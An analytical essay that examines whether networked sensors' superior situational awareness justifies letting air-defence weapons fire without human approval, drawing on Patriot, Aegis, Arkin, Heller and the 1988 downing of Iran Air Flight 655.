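# Does better machine situational awareness justify letting machines decide to kill?

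## The argument and the decision it concerns

An air-defence system detects objects in flight, identifies them and destroys those that threaten the people or places it protects. Some of these systems can do all of this without a person approving the shot. The US Army's Patriot, which entered service in 1984, has an automatic mode that fires unless the crew stops it, and the Phalanx gun, which defends warships against missiles at close range, has long been able to do much the same. Militaries have since linked the radars and other sensors of many units into networks, which can track more objects than any crew could, sooner and more precisely. Some engineers and lawyers conclude that weapons that use these networks should make more of the decisions to kill. Whether that follows depends on what a decision to fire involves and how much of it better sensing improves.

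The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026 has given the question some urgency. On 1 March an Iranian jet-powered drone hit an American outpost at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026) cites an unnamed official as saying that Army investigators determined the drone had evaded the defences, but officers told the Associated Press that the port had almost no defences against drones. Early the next morning, Kuwaiti time, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, blamed Kuwaiti air defences. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected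 in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relayed later reports that pointed instead to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot who was responding to drones. Central Command has not confirmed those reports.

Friendly fire brought down another American jet on 4 December, when an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Lee (2026), in *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz*, reported that officials first suspected an Iranian missile and two days later attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Abraham (2026), in *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft*, counts at least four American jets lost this way since the war began.

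A defender can fail by letting a hostile object through or by destroying a friendly one, and most precautions against one failure make the other more likely. The incidents establish little beyond that. None of the accounts attributes the choice of target to an automated system, and at least one of the shooters was another aircraft, so an advocate of automation can count the incidents as human errors. But the investigators have not yet published what the shooters could see. The shooters may have misread good information, or the information may have been wrong. More automation would help much more in the first case than in the second.

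### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a radar detects something moving low and fast over the sea toward a port. A single radar return proves little, since waves and birds also produce them. The computer uses repeated returns to build a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position, speed and course. It then uses the track's behaviour to classify the object, for example as an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile.

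After classifying what an object is, a crew has to identify whose it is. Identification usually starts with IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken or wrongly set transponder and an airliner carries no military codes. Crews therefore also check whether the object is following a commercial air lane, whether a scheduled flight is due, what its radar is emitting, whether anyone aboard answers a radio warning, and whether it is climbing or descending.

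If the object looks hostile, the crew applies the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when and at what a unit may fire and who may give permission. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the chain of command for the Patriot system. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. An engagement control station runs the battery, a battalion headquarters coordinates several stations, and an Air Force authority above them controls permission to engage. A short-range ballistic missile may well arrive before permission does, which is one reason armies have wanted machines that can fire sooner.

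After the launcher fires, a Patriot operator can still reverse the decision by aborting the missile in flight, but has little time to do so. The newest type of Patriot interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. It then homes on whatever the seeker finds, which may not be what the crew believed it was shooting at.

In Hawley's diagram of this cycle, the radar detects and classifies objects, while people contribute outside information and context, including whether an object is hostile and whether it is a valid target. For example, a commander may know that a damaged friendly jet is returning along an unusual route. The system cannot get that fact from any amount of radar data, so someone has to enter it into the network.

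### Who can stop the shot

People and machines can share this sequence in three main ways. In the first, a person approves each shot, and engineers say that person is "in the loop". In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, for example, the computer supports the engagement, but an operator must authorise each launch.

In the second arrangement, called supervisory control, the machine acts unless a person "on the loop" intervenes. Patriot's automatic mode is an example, though it gives the crew little control beyond a veto. Hawley calls it "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement logic as it runs.

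In the third arrangement, nobody guides the system or can intervene after activation. Hawley reserves the word "autonomy" for this case. American policy uses the term more broadly. The Pentagon's 2023 directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further operator input, even when an operator is watching and can override it. A politician and a critic may therefore disagree about whether the same weapons are autonomous because they define the word differently.

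The most important distinction for this argument is between the first arrangement and the other two. Delegation means letting a system select and engage a target without a person approving that engagement, whether or not someone could have stopped it. The usefulness of being able to stop an engagement depends on the crew's skill and how many seconds they have to act.

### Three levels of situational awareness

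The case for letting machines decide to kill usually starts from the claim that they have, or soon will have, better situational awareness than people. The standard account of situational awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer who developed it to describe pilots and other operators of fast-changing systems. Endsley distinguished three levels: perceiving what is present (level 1), understanding what it means for the task at hand (level 2), and projecting what it will do next (level 3).

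For the object approaching the port, level 1 is knowing its position, height and speed, and that it has not answered the IFF query. Level 2 is identifying it as an attack drone or a friendly jet with a dead transponder. Level 3 is predicting whether it will strike the port in ninety seconds or is about to turn for the runway behind the port.

Sensor networks are strong at level 1. At level 3, their strength depends on the object. Once a ballistic missile has burned its fuel, gravity and drag mostly determine its path, so a computer can project it far better than a person can. A piloted aircraft's next move depends on the pilot's intent, which is a level 2 problem. The claim of "better situational awareness" can therefore be true of position and speed while the dispute is about meaning. Much of the disagreement over automated weapons seems to come from people having different levels in mind.

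### The argument in five premises

No single author states the whole argument in the form below, but each step has defenders, and the conclusion needs all of them.

1. A sensor network perceives more, sooner and more precisely than any operator.
2. Its picture separates hostile from non-hostile objects better than operators do.
3. Its remaining errors are no worse than human ones in number, pattern or severity.
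4. A person set over it adds too little to justify the delay.
5. A decision to kill needs nothing that such a picture cannot supply.

Therefore machines should make more lethal decisions.

Premise 1 concerns perception and is the easiest to grant. The step from there to premise 2 is the step from Endsley's first level to the second, and it can fail because a network may track an airliner very precisely and still label it a bomber. Premise 3 includes the pattern and severity of errors because their number alone is a poor measure. A hundred crews might each make occasional mistakes for different reasons, while a hundred batteries running the same software might make fewer mistakes in an average year but then all make the same one at the same time.

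Premise 4 is comparative, since even a poor human check may be worth having if it takes two seconds and sixty are available. Premise 5 is a different kind of claim, which would remain open even if situational awareness were perfect, because someone would still have to decide how much certainty is enough and how much harm to bystanders is acceptable.

### Arkin's six advantages

The best-known engineering case comes from Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, written around 2010. Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, did not expect machines to behave perfectly in war. The claim was that they could come to behave better than soldiers do, and that fewer civilians would die as a result. Six reasons support it:

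1. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when identification is uncertain.
2. Designers will give it sensors better suited to the battlefield than human eyes and ears.
3. It can work without fear, anger or frustration.
4. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the habit under stress of bending new information to fit what one already believes. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.
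5. It can "integrate more information from more sources far faster" than a person before using lethal force, drawing on remote sensors and human intelligence across a military network.
6. Placed in a team with soldiers, it can monitor everyone's conduct and report abuses.

The second and fifth items amount to premise 1. The fourth goes further, because scenario fulfilment is a failure to understand data one already has, and a machine free of it would have an advantage at level 2. Arkin's paper contains both parts of the modern argument, about networked sensors and about the crew misreading their data.

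It is less clear how well the list applies to air defence. The first advantage comes from being expendable, not from seeing more. A robot on patrol can wait for certainty and risk being shot, but a battery that guards a barracks cannot, because waiting endangers the people inside. Arkin's main evidence about human failings also concerns cruelty and indifference, whereas a crew that fires on a friendly jet has usually made an honest mistake about what it was. That evidence includes a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, in which about 10% of soldiers and Marines in Iraq said they had mistreated noncombatants, and fewer than half in either service (47% in the Army, 38% in the Marines) thought that noncombatants were owed respectful treatment.

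Arkin acknowledged that premise 2 depended on solving "daunting problems." The hardest, still unsolved, was developing perceptual algorithms that could discriminate between targets better than people do, especially between combatants and noncombatants. The list is therefore a forecast of what machines might manage.

### Heller's case from human fallibility

About thirteen years later, Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, added a fuller account of the human soldier to the argument. In his 2023 article *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he contends that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and acts as intended. Decades of psychology research describe people differently.

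Two of the experiments Heller cites come from air defence. In one, Patriot operators judged aircraft that appeared one at a time on their screens and gave partly conflicting signs of being friend or foe. The order of the signs affected their judgments. When the misleading sign came early, operators tended to stick with it and discount the accurate information that followed. In the other, trained officers from shipboard anti-air-warfare teams worked through six simulated scenarios of 18 minutes each. They neglected base rates (how common hostile aircraft were), gave too little weight to the reliability of their sources, and recalled more of the evidence that supported their final answer. Experienced officers did no better than novices, which weakens the case for more training as a remedy.

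Heller then turns to people who supervise machines. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of such weapons, has proposed that a human controller should have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a quick way to call off the attack. Heller replies that real controllers trust reliable machines too much, trust visibly fallible ones too little, and cannot stay alert through long uneventful stretches. These problems get worse as combat speeds up. In summary, Heller writes that "humans are the problem, not the solution" in complying with the laws of war.

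This is strong evidence that people handle ambiguous information badly, but weaker evidence that machines would handle the same information well. The accuracy figures offered for machine recognition don't involve radar tracks. They are about 95% for a Chinese company's system that sorts photographs of consumer goods, and a similar figure for a commercial scanner that recognises certain types of gun. Hawley's experience also suggests caution. Patriot's engagement algorithms were "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and the officers in the experiments went wrong in the same kinds of situation. If supervisors tend to approve a machine's mistakes, that is a reason to doubt their value, as Heller says, but it also means that the machine has to be right without help, so premise 4 depends rather heavily on premise 3.

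Heller's position is more subtle than premise 5. Heller argues that most targeting law depends on outward signs, such as a uniform, raised hands or the firing of a weapon, which machines can learn to recognise. Heller grants that machines will struggle in some settings to judge whether expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain, but answers that soldiers are no better at it. Heller also argues that the machine doesn't really decide, because it carries out targeting rules that people chose earlier, "in the cooler moments before combat begins", when fear and haste distort judgment less. Heller would therefore have people certify a weapon beforehand and not intervene during the fight. Many critics object that each killing morally requires a fresh human decision. There is also a practical difficulty, because whoever writes the rules in advance has to foresee cases like the damaged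 jet on the unusual route.

### Two conclusions of very different strength

The claim that machines should make more lethal decisions has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that militaries should delegate these decisions to machines in some settings, which they can specify ahead of time. The strong version is that they should do so wherever the machine has better situational awareness than the crew.

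Even people with long experience of what goes wrong with automated weapons accept the weak conclusion. Hawley tried in the early 1990s to talk the Army out of relying on Patriot's automatic mode. Yet he supports a high level of automation against a saturation attack, in which so many ballistic missiles arrive together that operators could not keep up if they approved each shot or supervised too closely. Heller cites a similar list from the lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman: "machine-on-machine" encounters, such as missile defence, and places with few or no civilians, such as the water around an enemy submarine.

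In these cases much of the justification comes from the setting, whereas the strong conclusion would base it on the sensors. Patriot's history is an example. Its automatic mode descends from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Little else would have been flying there, and a mistaken shot would have mattered far less than a missed warhead. Patriot adopted the same engagement logic much lower down, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, where the chance of misclassifying or misidentifying a track is considerably greater. Hawley considers the automatic mode entirely appropriate for Safeguard but a mistake for Patriot when used against ordinary aircraft.

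Heller comes close to the strong conclusion in writing that warfare without human control "promises less unnecessary death and destruction, not more". Even this is partly a prediction, since Heller elsewhere treats superior machine compliance with the law as "only a matter of time". Arkin's version is conditional in the same way, and neither writer proposes handing decisions to a machine that performs worse than a soldier. Both leave open how a commander would know, before the machine first fired in error, that it met this condition in the setting and against the enemy at hand.

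The weak conclusion also has a gap, because calling missile defence a machine-on-machine encounter assumes that the computer has classified the object correctly. If it has labelled a fighter aircraft as a missile, there is a crew on board, and the condition that was supposed to make delegation safe is not met.

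## How separate sensors become one picture

Premise 1 is that a sensor network perceives more, sooner and more precisely than any operator. An operator without a network depends on one radar, which is often not enough because echoes fade, terrain blocks the beam, and both nature and enemy countermeasures produce spurious signals (Bath 2002, *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*). Bath, who led the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory group that developed the algorithms for the US Navy's sensor network, concludes that in general no single ship, aircraft or land unit can build a complete picture of the airspace.

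Sensor fusion combines the partial pictures from separate sensors into one set of tracks. Its benefit depends partly on how early the data are combined. Many systems condense each sensor's data before passing them on, which loses information, so Newman and Mitzel (2013) recommend fusing data as close to the raw sensor feed as possible.

### From anonymous reports to a track

Suppose a radar at the port and a ship offshore both detect the low, fast object from the earlier example. The computer must put their reports into the same coordinates and on the same clock before combining them. If the ship's radar points half a degree off the direction recorded in the computer, an object 60 nautical miles away will appear about half a nautical mile out of place. Small timing errors matter too, since a jet flying at 500 knots covers more than 800 feet in a second.

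The computer then works out which reports belong to which object. This is difficult because radar detections are largely "anonymous", as Bath puts it, meaning that they look alike whatever produced them. The computer therefore matches reports to tracks mainly by position. It predicts where each tracked object should be now and calculates a region around that point that should contain the object 99% of the time. It calculates a similar region around the position in the new report. If the two regions overlap, the report is a candidate for that track.

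Once it has matched a report to a track, the computer updates its estimate:

*new estimate = predicted position + gain × (measured position − predicted position)*

If the radar reports the object 100 feet east of the prediction and the gain is 0.3, the estimate moves 30 feet east. A low gain smooths out measurement errors, but the track lags when the object turns. A high gain keeps up with turns but also follows the errors. The Kalman filter, the most general method of setting the gain, compares the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the measurement. The computer then predicts where the object will be at the next report, and the cycle repeats.

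Most of the serious mistakes happen at the matching step. When two aircraft fly close together, the system can assign each one's sensor reports to the other's track, so that each track follows the wrong aircraft. Any friendly or hostile labels the crew has already applied stay with the tracks. A missile fired at the "hostile" track then flies toward the friendly aircraft, and nobody fires at the hostile one, which is now marked friendly.

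Engineers can make swaps rarer with stricter matching rules, but the computer may then split one aircraft into two tracks. Bath considers this less serious than a swap, though it can waste a salvo of missiles and makes operators trust the picture less. The best protection against both errors is a more accurate track, because a smaller region of uncertainty is less likely to include a neighbour's reports. For example, an early-warning aircraft's radar may update too slowly to tell nearby objects apart. Matching its reports to a track that already includes data from a faster surface radar can make a swap at least ten times less likely.

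### What a second angle adds

Fusion improves position estimates most when the radars look at an object from different directions. A modern radar can measure distance to within about 20 feet, according to Bath, but an antenna small enough for a ship or aircraft cannot measure angle nearly as well. If the port's radar has an angular error of a tenth of a degree, its estimate of an object's position 60 nautical miles away could be off by about 640 feet to either side. The object could be anywhere in a strip that is very thin along the line of sight and more than 1,200 feet wide across it.

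Suppose the ship is also 60 nautical miles from the object, but views it at a right angle to the port's line of sight. Its radar produces a strip of the same shape, turned by 90 degrees. The object must be where the two strips cross, in a patch that extends only about 20 feet from its centre in each direction. Each radar's good measurement of distance makes up for the other's poor measurement of angle. A second radar next to the first would help much less, since averaging two equally wide strips narrows the error by only about 30%.

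My figures for the angular error and the geometry are illustrative, but Bath puts the real gain at a factor of ten or more when the viewing angles differ significantly.

The calculation works only if the computer has precise data on the shape and orientation of each strip, so a poorly aligned radar can make the fused position less accurate.

### What each network shares

Link 16, a radio data link widely used by American and allied forces, shares finished tracks. The units on the link agree which of them has the best track of an object, and only that unit transmits it. Every other unit can then choose between its own track and the one it receives. This needs little radio capacity and shows a crew objects beyond the range of its own radar. But the link selects one radar's track instead of combining several, so it loses the gain from crossing two strips.

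*The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), by staff at the Applied Physics Laboratory, describes the Navy system of that name (CEC). Each unit sends all the others its unfiltered measurements of range, bearing and elevation, along with replies to IFF queries. Every unit then runs the same calculation on the same data, giving more weight to the more accurate sensors, and so arrives at the same picture. The network corrects alignment errors by comparing local and remote measurements, and atomic clocks keep the units synchronised to within microseconds. If one ship's radar loses an object, the network continues tracking it with data from the other units.

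Sharing measurements matters most for objects that can manoeuvre. When two identical radars pool their measurements, the track is updated twice as often, which cuts its lag behind a turning object to a quarter. Combining two finished tracks leaves that lag unchanged, because each radar's filter still updates at the original rate. For a ballistic object coasting above the atmosphere, which barely deviates from its predicted path, the two methods work about equally well.

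A CEC ship can fire at an object that its own radar has never detected, using another ship's data to guide the missile. *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* (Grant, 2002) reports that in a four-hour stress test in February 2001, a CEC network of 11 units handled 800 to 1,000 tracks over an area of 700 by 800 nautical miles. No crew could maintain that many tracks by hand. By 2018 the Navy and Marine Corps had CEC on more than 140 ships, aircraft and land units, according to a note in the reprint of Bath's article.

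The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) applies a similar idea to land-based defences that the Army originally built to work separately. *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* (Williams, 2026) describes it as combining data from many sensors into a single air picture, which commanders can use to assign the best weapon for each target. It therefore goes further than Link 16, which selects one track, although Williams does not specify how much each radar filters its data before sending them. In a test described in Shephard Media's *IAMD Battle Command System in new test*, a drone standing in for a cruise missile flew too low for the Patriot radar to detect, and IBCS used a combined track from two smaller Sentinel radars to work out how to engage it.

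The shared picture depends on the radio links. In Bath's calculations, the uncertainty of a track grows sharply once the network loses more than about 1% of its messages. Delay also increases uncertainty. If a radar measures every 2 seconds but the network passes on an update only every 12 seconds, a user may have to extrapolate for up to 14 seconds. That makes the region of uncertainty three to five times as large, depending on the radar's accuracy. More sensors also produce more false tracks, and a rate that is acceptable on one ship is often too high for a whole network. CEC therefore includes extra processing to remove them.

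### How a track gets an identity

A precise track still needs an object type and an identity. Speed, height and path help with the type, since few aircraft follow the arc of a ballistic missile. Identity usually requires other information, mainly from IFF, which works only if the aircraft replies. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993) that because a missing reply proves little, IFF becomes really useful only when almost every friendly aircraft carries working equipment. The equipment can also be unreliable, and the Defense Science Board (2005) found that the IFF mode used in Iraq in 2003 performed very poorly.

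Other methods do not need the aircraft's cooperation. A sensor may pick up emissions from a radar that only the enemy uses, or measure features that reveal the aircraft's type. Type was a good guide to identity when NATO faced the Warsaw Pact, because each side flew its own designs. It was less reliable in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq and its opponent France had some of the same French-made aircraft.

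Networks can improve this kind of recognition. Grant describes future high-resolution radars that would measure the main structural parts of an aircraft, and calculates that views from several angles would greatly raise the chance of identifying its type correctly. But CEC as Grant described it distributed only radar and IFF data. The identity of many threatening aircraft "must be inferred" from the fact that they were not known friends and were flying suspiciously.

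CEC automates part of that inference. An operator on one designated unit enters rules that combine IFF replies with an object's speed and its position relative to borders and air lanes, and every unit applies them. The rules contain human choices about what to assume when the evidence is unclear. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, defenders of an aircraft carrier treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least harmless. Fighters defending a wide area, with more defences behind them, assume that an unknown aircraft may be friendly. Two crews could therefore reasonably identify the same aircraft differently from identical data.

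### What three agreeing reports are worth

Several sensors that each provide some evidence of identity can be much more convincing together than any one of them. Suppose that one object in every 100 is hostile. Each sensor reports "hostile" for 90% of hostile objects and, mistakenly, for 5% of the others. Among 10,000 objects, 100 are hostile and 9,900 are not, which gives these results:

| Sensors that all report "hostile" | Hostile objects | Other objects | Chance that the object is hostile |
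|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 495 | about 15% |
| Two | 81 | about 25 | about 77% |
| Three | about 73 | about 1 | about 98% |

A single report is weak evidence, even from a sensor that seems accurate, because harmless objects far outnumber hostile ones and some of them trigger false reports. Each "hostile" report multiplies the odds that the object is hostile by 18 (90% divided by 5%), so three reports raise the odds from 1:99 to roughly 59:1. If two sensors report "hostile" and the third does not, the probability falls back to about 26%. But waiting for all three to agree would miss about 27 of the 100 hostile objects, because each of those would fail to trigger at least one sensor.

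These figures hold only if the sensors' errors are independent given what the object is, so that when the object is harmless, a false report from one sensor doesn't make a false report from another more likely. If the same fault always causes all three sensors to err together, three reports provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at about 15%.

To help identify an aircraft, the reports must also contain evidence about its identity. Two radars that measure only position and speed may give almost identical positions for an aircraft without providing two separate pieces of evidence about whose it is. A radar, an IFF receiver and a sensor that detects radar emissions are a better combination because they measure different things.

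### Results in tests and in combat

Recent tests support the claim about tracking. *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) reports that on 2 October 2025, soldiers using IBCS shot down two manoeuvring cruise missile targets with one interceptor each. The Army describes the conditions as "contested", and an earlier test in 2021 included a target carrying a jammer. WebWire's *Tested and Trusted*, a press release about a further test in July 2026, counts that test as the system's 34th consecutive successful flight test. These are good results for tracking and guidance but weaker evidence about identification, since Pierce mentions no friendly or civilian aircraft that the soldiers had to tell apart from the targets.

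The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, is more cautious about American missile defences as a whole. In its fiscal year 2025 report, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the office says the network linking them relayed threat information between systems in demanding real-world events. It also found that Patriot showed "some capability" when Iran fired a salvo at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar during the 12-day war of 2025. But it lists the systems' ability to work together among its top five concerns, and criticises the Missile Defense Agency for often designing flight tests to demonstrate a new capability, with too little attention to realistic combat conditions.

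The numbers were much larger in the 2026 war with Iran. By 8 March, the United Arab Emirates had detected 238 ballistic missiles and destroyed 221, or about 93%, according to defence ministry figures in Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 16 ballistic missiles, 113 UAVs* (2026). Fifteen others fell into the sea and two landed in the country. The Emirates also intercepted 1,342 of 1,422 drones, about 94%. Defenders could hardly have done this without accurately tracking many fast objects at once.

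Ukraine's record is more uneven. Its overall interception rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026, according to official figures reported in Kossov's *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026). In October its forces intercepted more than 8,000 drones and missiles, but only 11 were Iskander-M or KN-23 ballistic missiles, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). From September to November, Ukraine stopped only 8% of Russia's ballistic and hypersonic missiles, according to an analysis of Air Force data in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Stopping a missile requires enough interceptors that are fast enough and in the right place, as well as good tracking, so the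 low rate doesn't necessarily mean that Ukraine tracks these missiles badly.

These interception rates also leave out mistaken shots. A battery that fired at everything in the sky would have a very high interception rate while destroying friendly aircraft and airliners. The rates are therefore much better evidence that defenders can find and hit objects than that they can tell whose objects they are.

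Premise 1 is therefore largely sound for position and speed, as long as the sensors are well aligned and the radio links keep working. Identifying an object still depends on signals from cooperative aircraft and on inference from the object's type and behaviour. With a second radar at a good angle, the crew at the port could know the approaching object's position to within a few dozen feet and still not know whether it was an attack drone or a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

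## Crews who misread the data or lacked it

Premise 2 is that a network's picture separates hostile from non-hostile objects better than operators do. This can be true even when the picture is unclear, as long as crews make worse use of the same data. The best evidence is an incident in which a warship's computer held the correct height, speed and IFF code of an airliner while the crew told the captain something else.

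### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that uses a powerful radar and computers to track many objects at once. About seven minutes after the radar first detected the airliner, the ship's missiles hit it and killed all 290 people on board.

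Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry, which the Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Magnetic tapes had recorded the Aegis data second by second, so the investigators could compare the data with what the crew reported at the time and remembered afterwards.

| | Aegis recording | Crew reports and recollections |
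|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Also a Mode II reply, code 1100 |
| Height | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet at impact | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed just before firing | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from its centre | Leaving the airway and turning to attack |

The IFF error came first. Any aircraft can reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters used code 1100. The Mode II reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The sailor in charge of identification had queried the airliner from a separate panel, which accepted replies only from a chosen distance and did not adjust that distance as the airliner moved. The sailor did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds, so the panel kept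 picking up replies from the airfield. Atmospheric conditions contributed by carrying radio signals unusually far over the water.

Aegis matched IFF replies to tracks automatically and never attached a Mode II code to this track. The sailor had in effect done the matching by hand and made a mistake.

After the sailor announced an F-14, the crew did little to correct the mistake. Someone checked the airline timetable but found no matching flight, partly because Flight 655 was 27 minutes late. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* also attributes the oversight to the dark control room and a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge the warning.

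Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible air threat and deciding to fire. For most of that time he was directing the fight with the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and equipment around the control room. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, a sailor whose job was to pass on track information began reporting that it was descending. Twenty to 30 seconds later, Rogers decided to fire.

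The airliner's track number had also changed. Vincennes first reported it over its data link as 4474, but the system then carried it as 4131. Two minutes before the ship fired its missiles, 4474 referred to another aircraft 110 miles away, and one operator called up that track for five seconds. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the ship later reported for the airliner. The similar speeds may be a coincidence, since the other aircraft's height of 11,900 feet does not match the crew's reports, and Fogarty concluded that tracks had not been mixed up on the data link. But anyone who asked about 4474 at that point would have received accurate data about the other aircraft instead of the airliner.

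### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty found nothing in the equipment that explained the reports of a descent, so he consulted Navy medical specialists in combat stress. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", the unconscious bending of new information to fit a settled belief. The sailor who reported the descent had no doubt that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings. A descent fitted that belief, even though the sailor's display showed the aircraft climbing.

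The mistake then passed up the chain because nobody checked it. The sailor thought the officer coordinating the ship's air defence was weak and inexperienced, and took over some of the leadership. He used every gap on the command circuit to repeat his warnings, and by the end he was yelling. Rogers's main adviser on air threats could have read the true height from the console in front of him, but he trusted shipmates he knew to be reliable. He testified, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people."

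Arkin hoped machines would lack this habit, and Aegis kept recording a climb after the crew had decided the aircraft was an F-14. But scenario fulfilment is only one possible explanation for the reported descent. Fogarty also thought that the sailor might have read out only the distance, which listeners took for height, or might have confused the two figures on the display. Distances of 12, 11 and then 10 miles could easily sound like heights of 12,000, 11,000 and 10,000 feet.

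Some of the crew's memories are unreliable too. At least one sailor remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when it was falling toward the sea.

The design of the displays made either mistake harder to catch. Rogers and his senior officers relied on large screens that could not show an aircraft's altitude, so they had to read it from a smaller display or ask. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and recommended that engineers consider adding "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens. That change would have shown the captain the machine's better data and left the decision to fire with him.

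Part of the problem was that Aegis had the right height, but its designers had not made it easy for the captain to see. The contrast in Time's title *Blaming Men Not Machines*, which summed up the early leaks from the inquiry, is therefore too simple.

### What Aegis would have done alone

Fogarty came close to endorsing premise 2. He wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the Aegis data for tactical information, he "might not have engaged". Crowe doubted that the errors had changed the outcome. He reasoned that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also did not think the reported descent was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. General George Crist, who then led US Central Command, thought that the report of a rapid descent may have been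 pivotal.

The disagreement matters because an automatic system would have avoided the crew's two main errors but would still have had to identify the aircraft. As the airliner came within ten miles, the correct data showed it climbing inside an airway and transmitting a civilian-style code. They also showed that it had come from an airfield that fighters used, was flying straight toward the ship and was not answering warnings. The radar could not show its size, and Crowe pointed out that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

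The machine's next action would have depended on its rules. If it had been programmed to fire on any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within ten miles, it would have destroyed Flight 655 even with perfect information about its height. A rule to spare any climbing aircraft that used a Mode III code inside an airway would have saved the 290 people aboard. But Iranian military aircraft had used every IFF mode and sometimes flown along commercial routes, so an attacker who learned that rule could have exploited it.

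Heller would answer that people can choose such rules more wisely before the fighting starts. Fogarty's recommendation gives some reason for doubt. Working after the disaster and under no threat, he proposed telling Iran that American ships would presume an aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran harmless only if it was above 25,000 feet. Flight 655 had clearance to climb to 14,000 feet. A machine applying Fogarty's rule to the flight that morning would not have presumed it harmless, although announcing the rule beforehand might have prevented the disaster by leading the airline to fly higher. In his draft warning to Iran, Fogarty conceded that no navy was "capable of assessing the intentions of an aircraft in flight".

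Whoever wrote the rules would also have had to decide how much weight to give an aircraft's failure to answer warnings. Vincennes sent repeated warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies, but the wording did not make clear which aircraft they were for. One was addressed to an "Iranian F-14". Crowe called it significantly negligent that the airliner did not monitor the civilian frequency and respond. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen to it.

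The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, ran its own inquiry, which found the airliner's flight crew properly qualified, with no sign that they were unfit to fly (*Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation*, 1989). A resolution by ICAO's governing council attributed the loss to "events and errors in identification of the aircraft" (reproduced in *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization*, 1992). If programmers had made the same assumption about silence as the warship's crew, the machine would also have counted the airliner's silence against it.

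Past data also would not have settled whether the aircraft was a fighter or an airliner. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. Yet more than 1,000 commercial flights a week operated in the Gulf region. Crews had challenged mainly aircraft that already looked suspicious, so a program trained on the challenges would have tended to classify the aircraft as a fighter, while one trained on all the traffic would have tended to classify it as an airliner. Someone would have had to decide which data applied to an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas during a gunfight.

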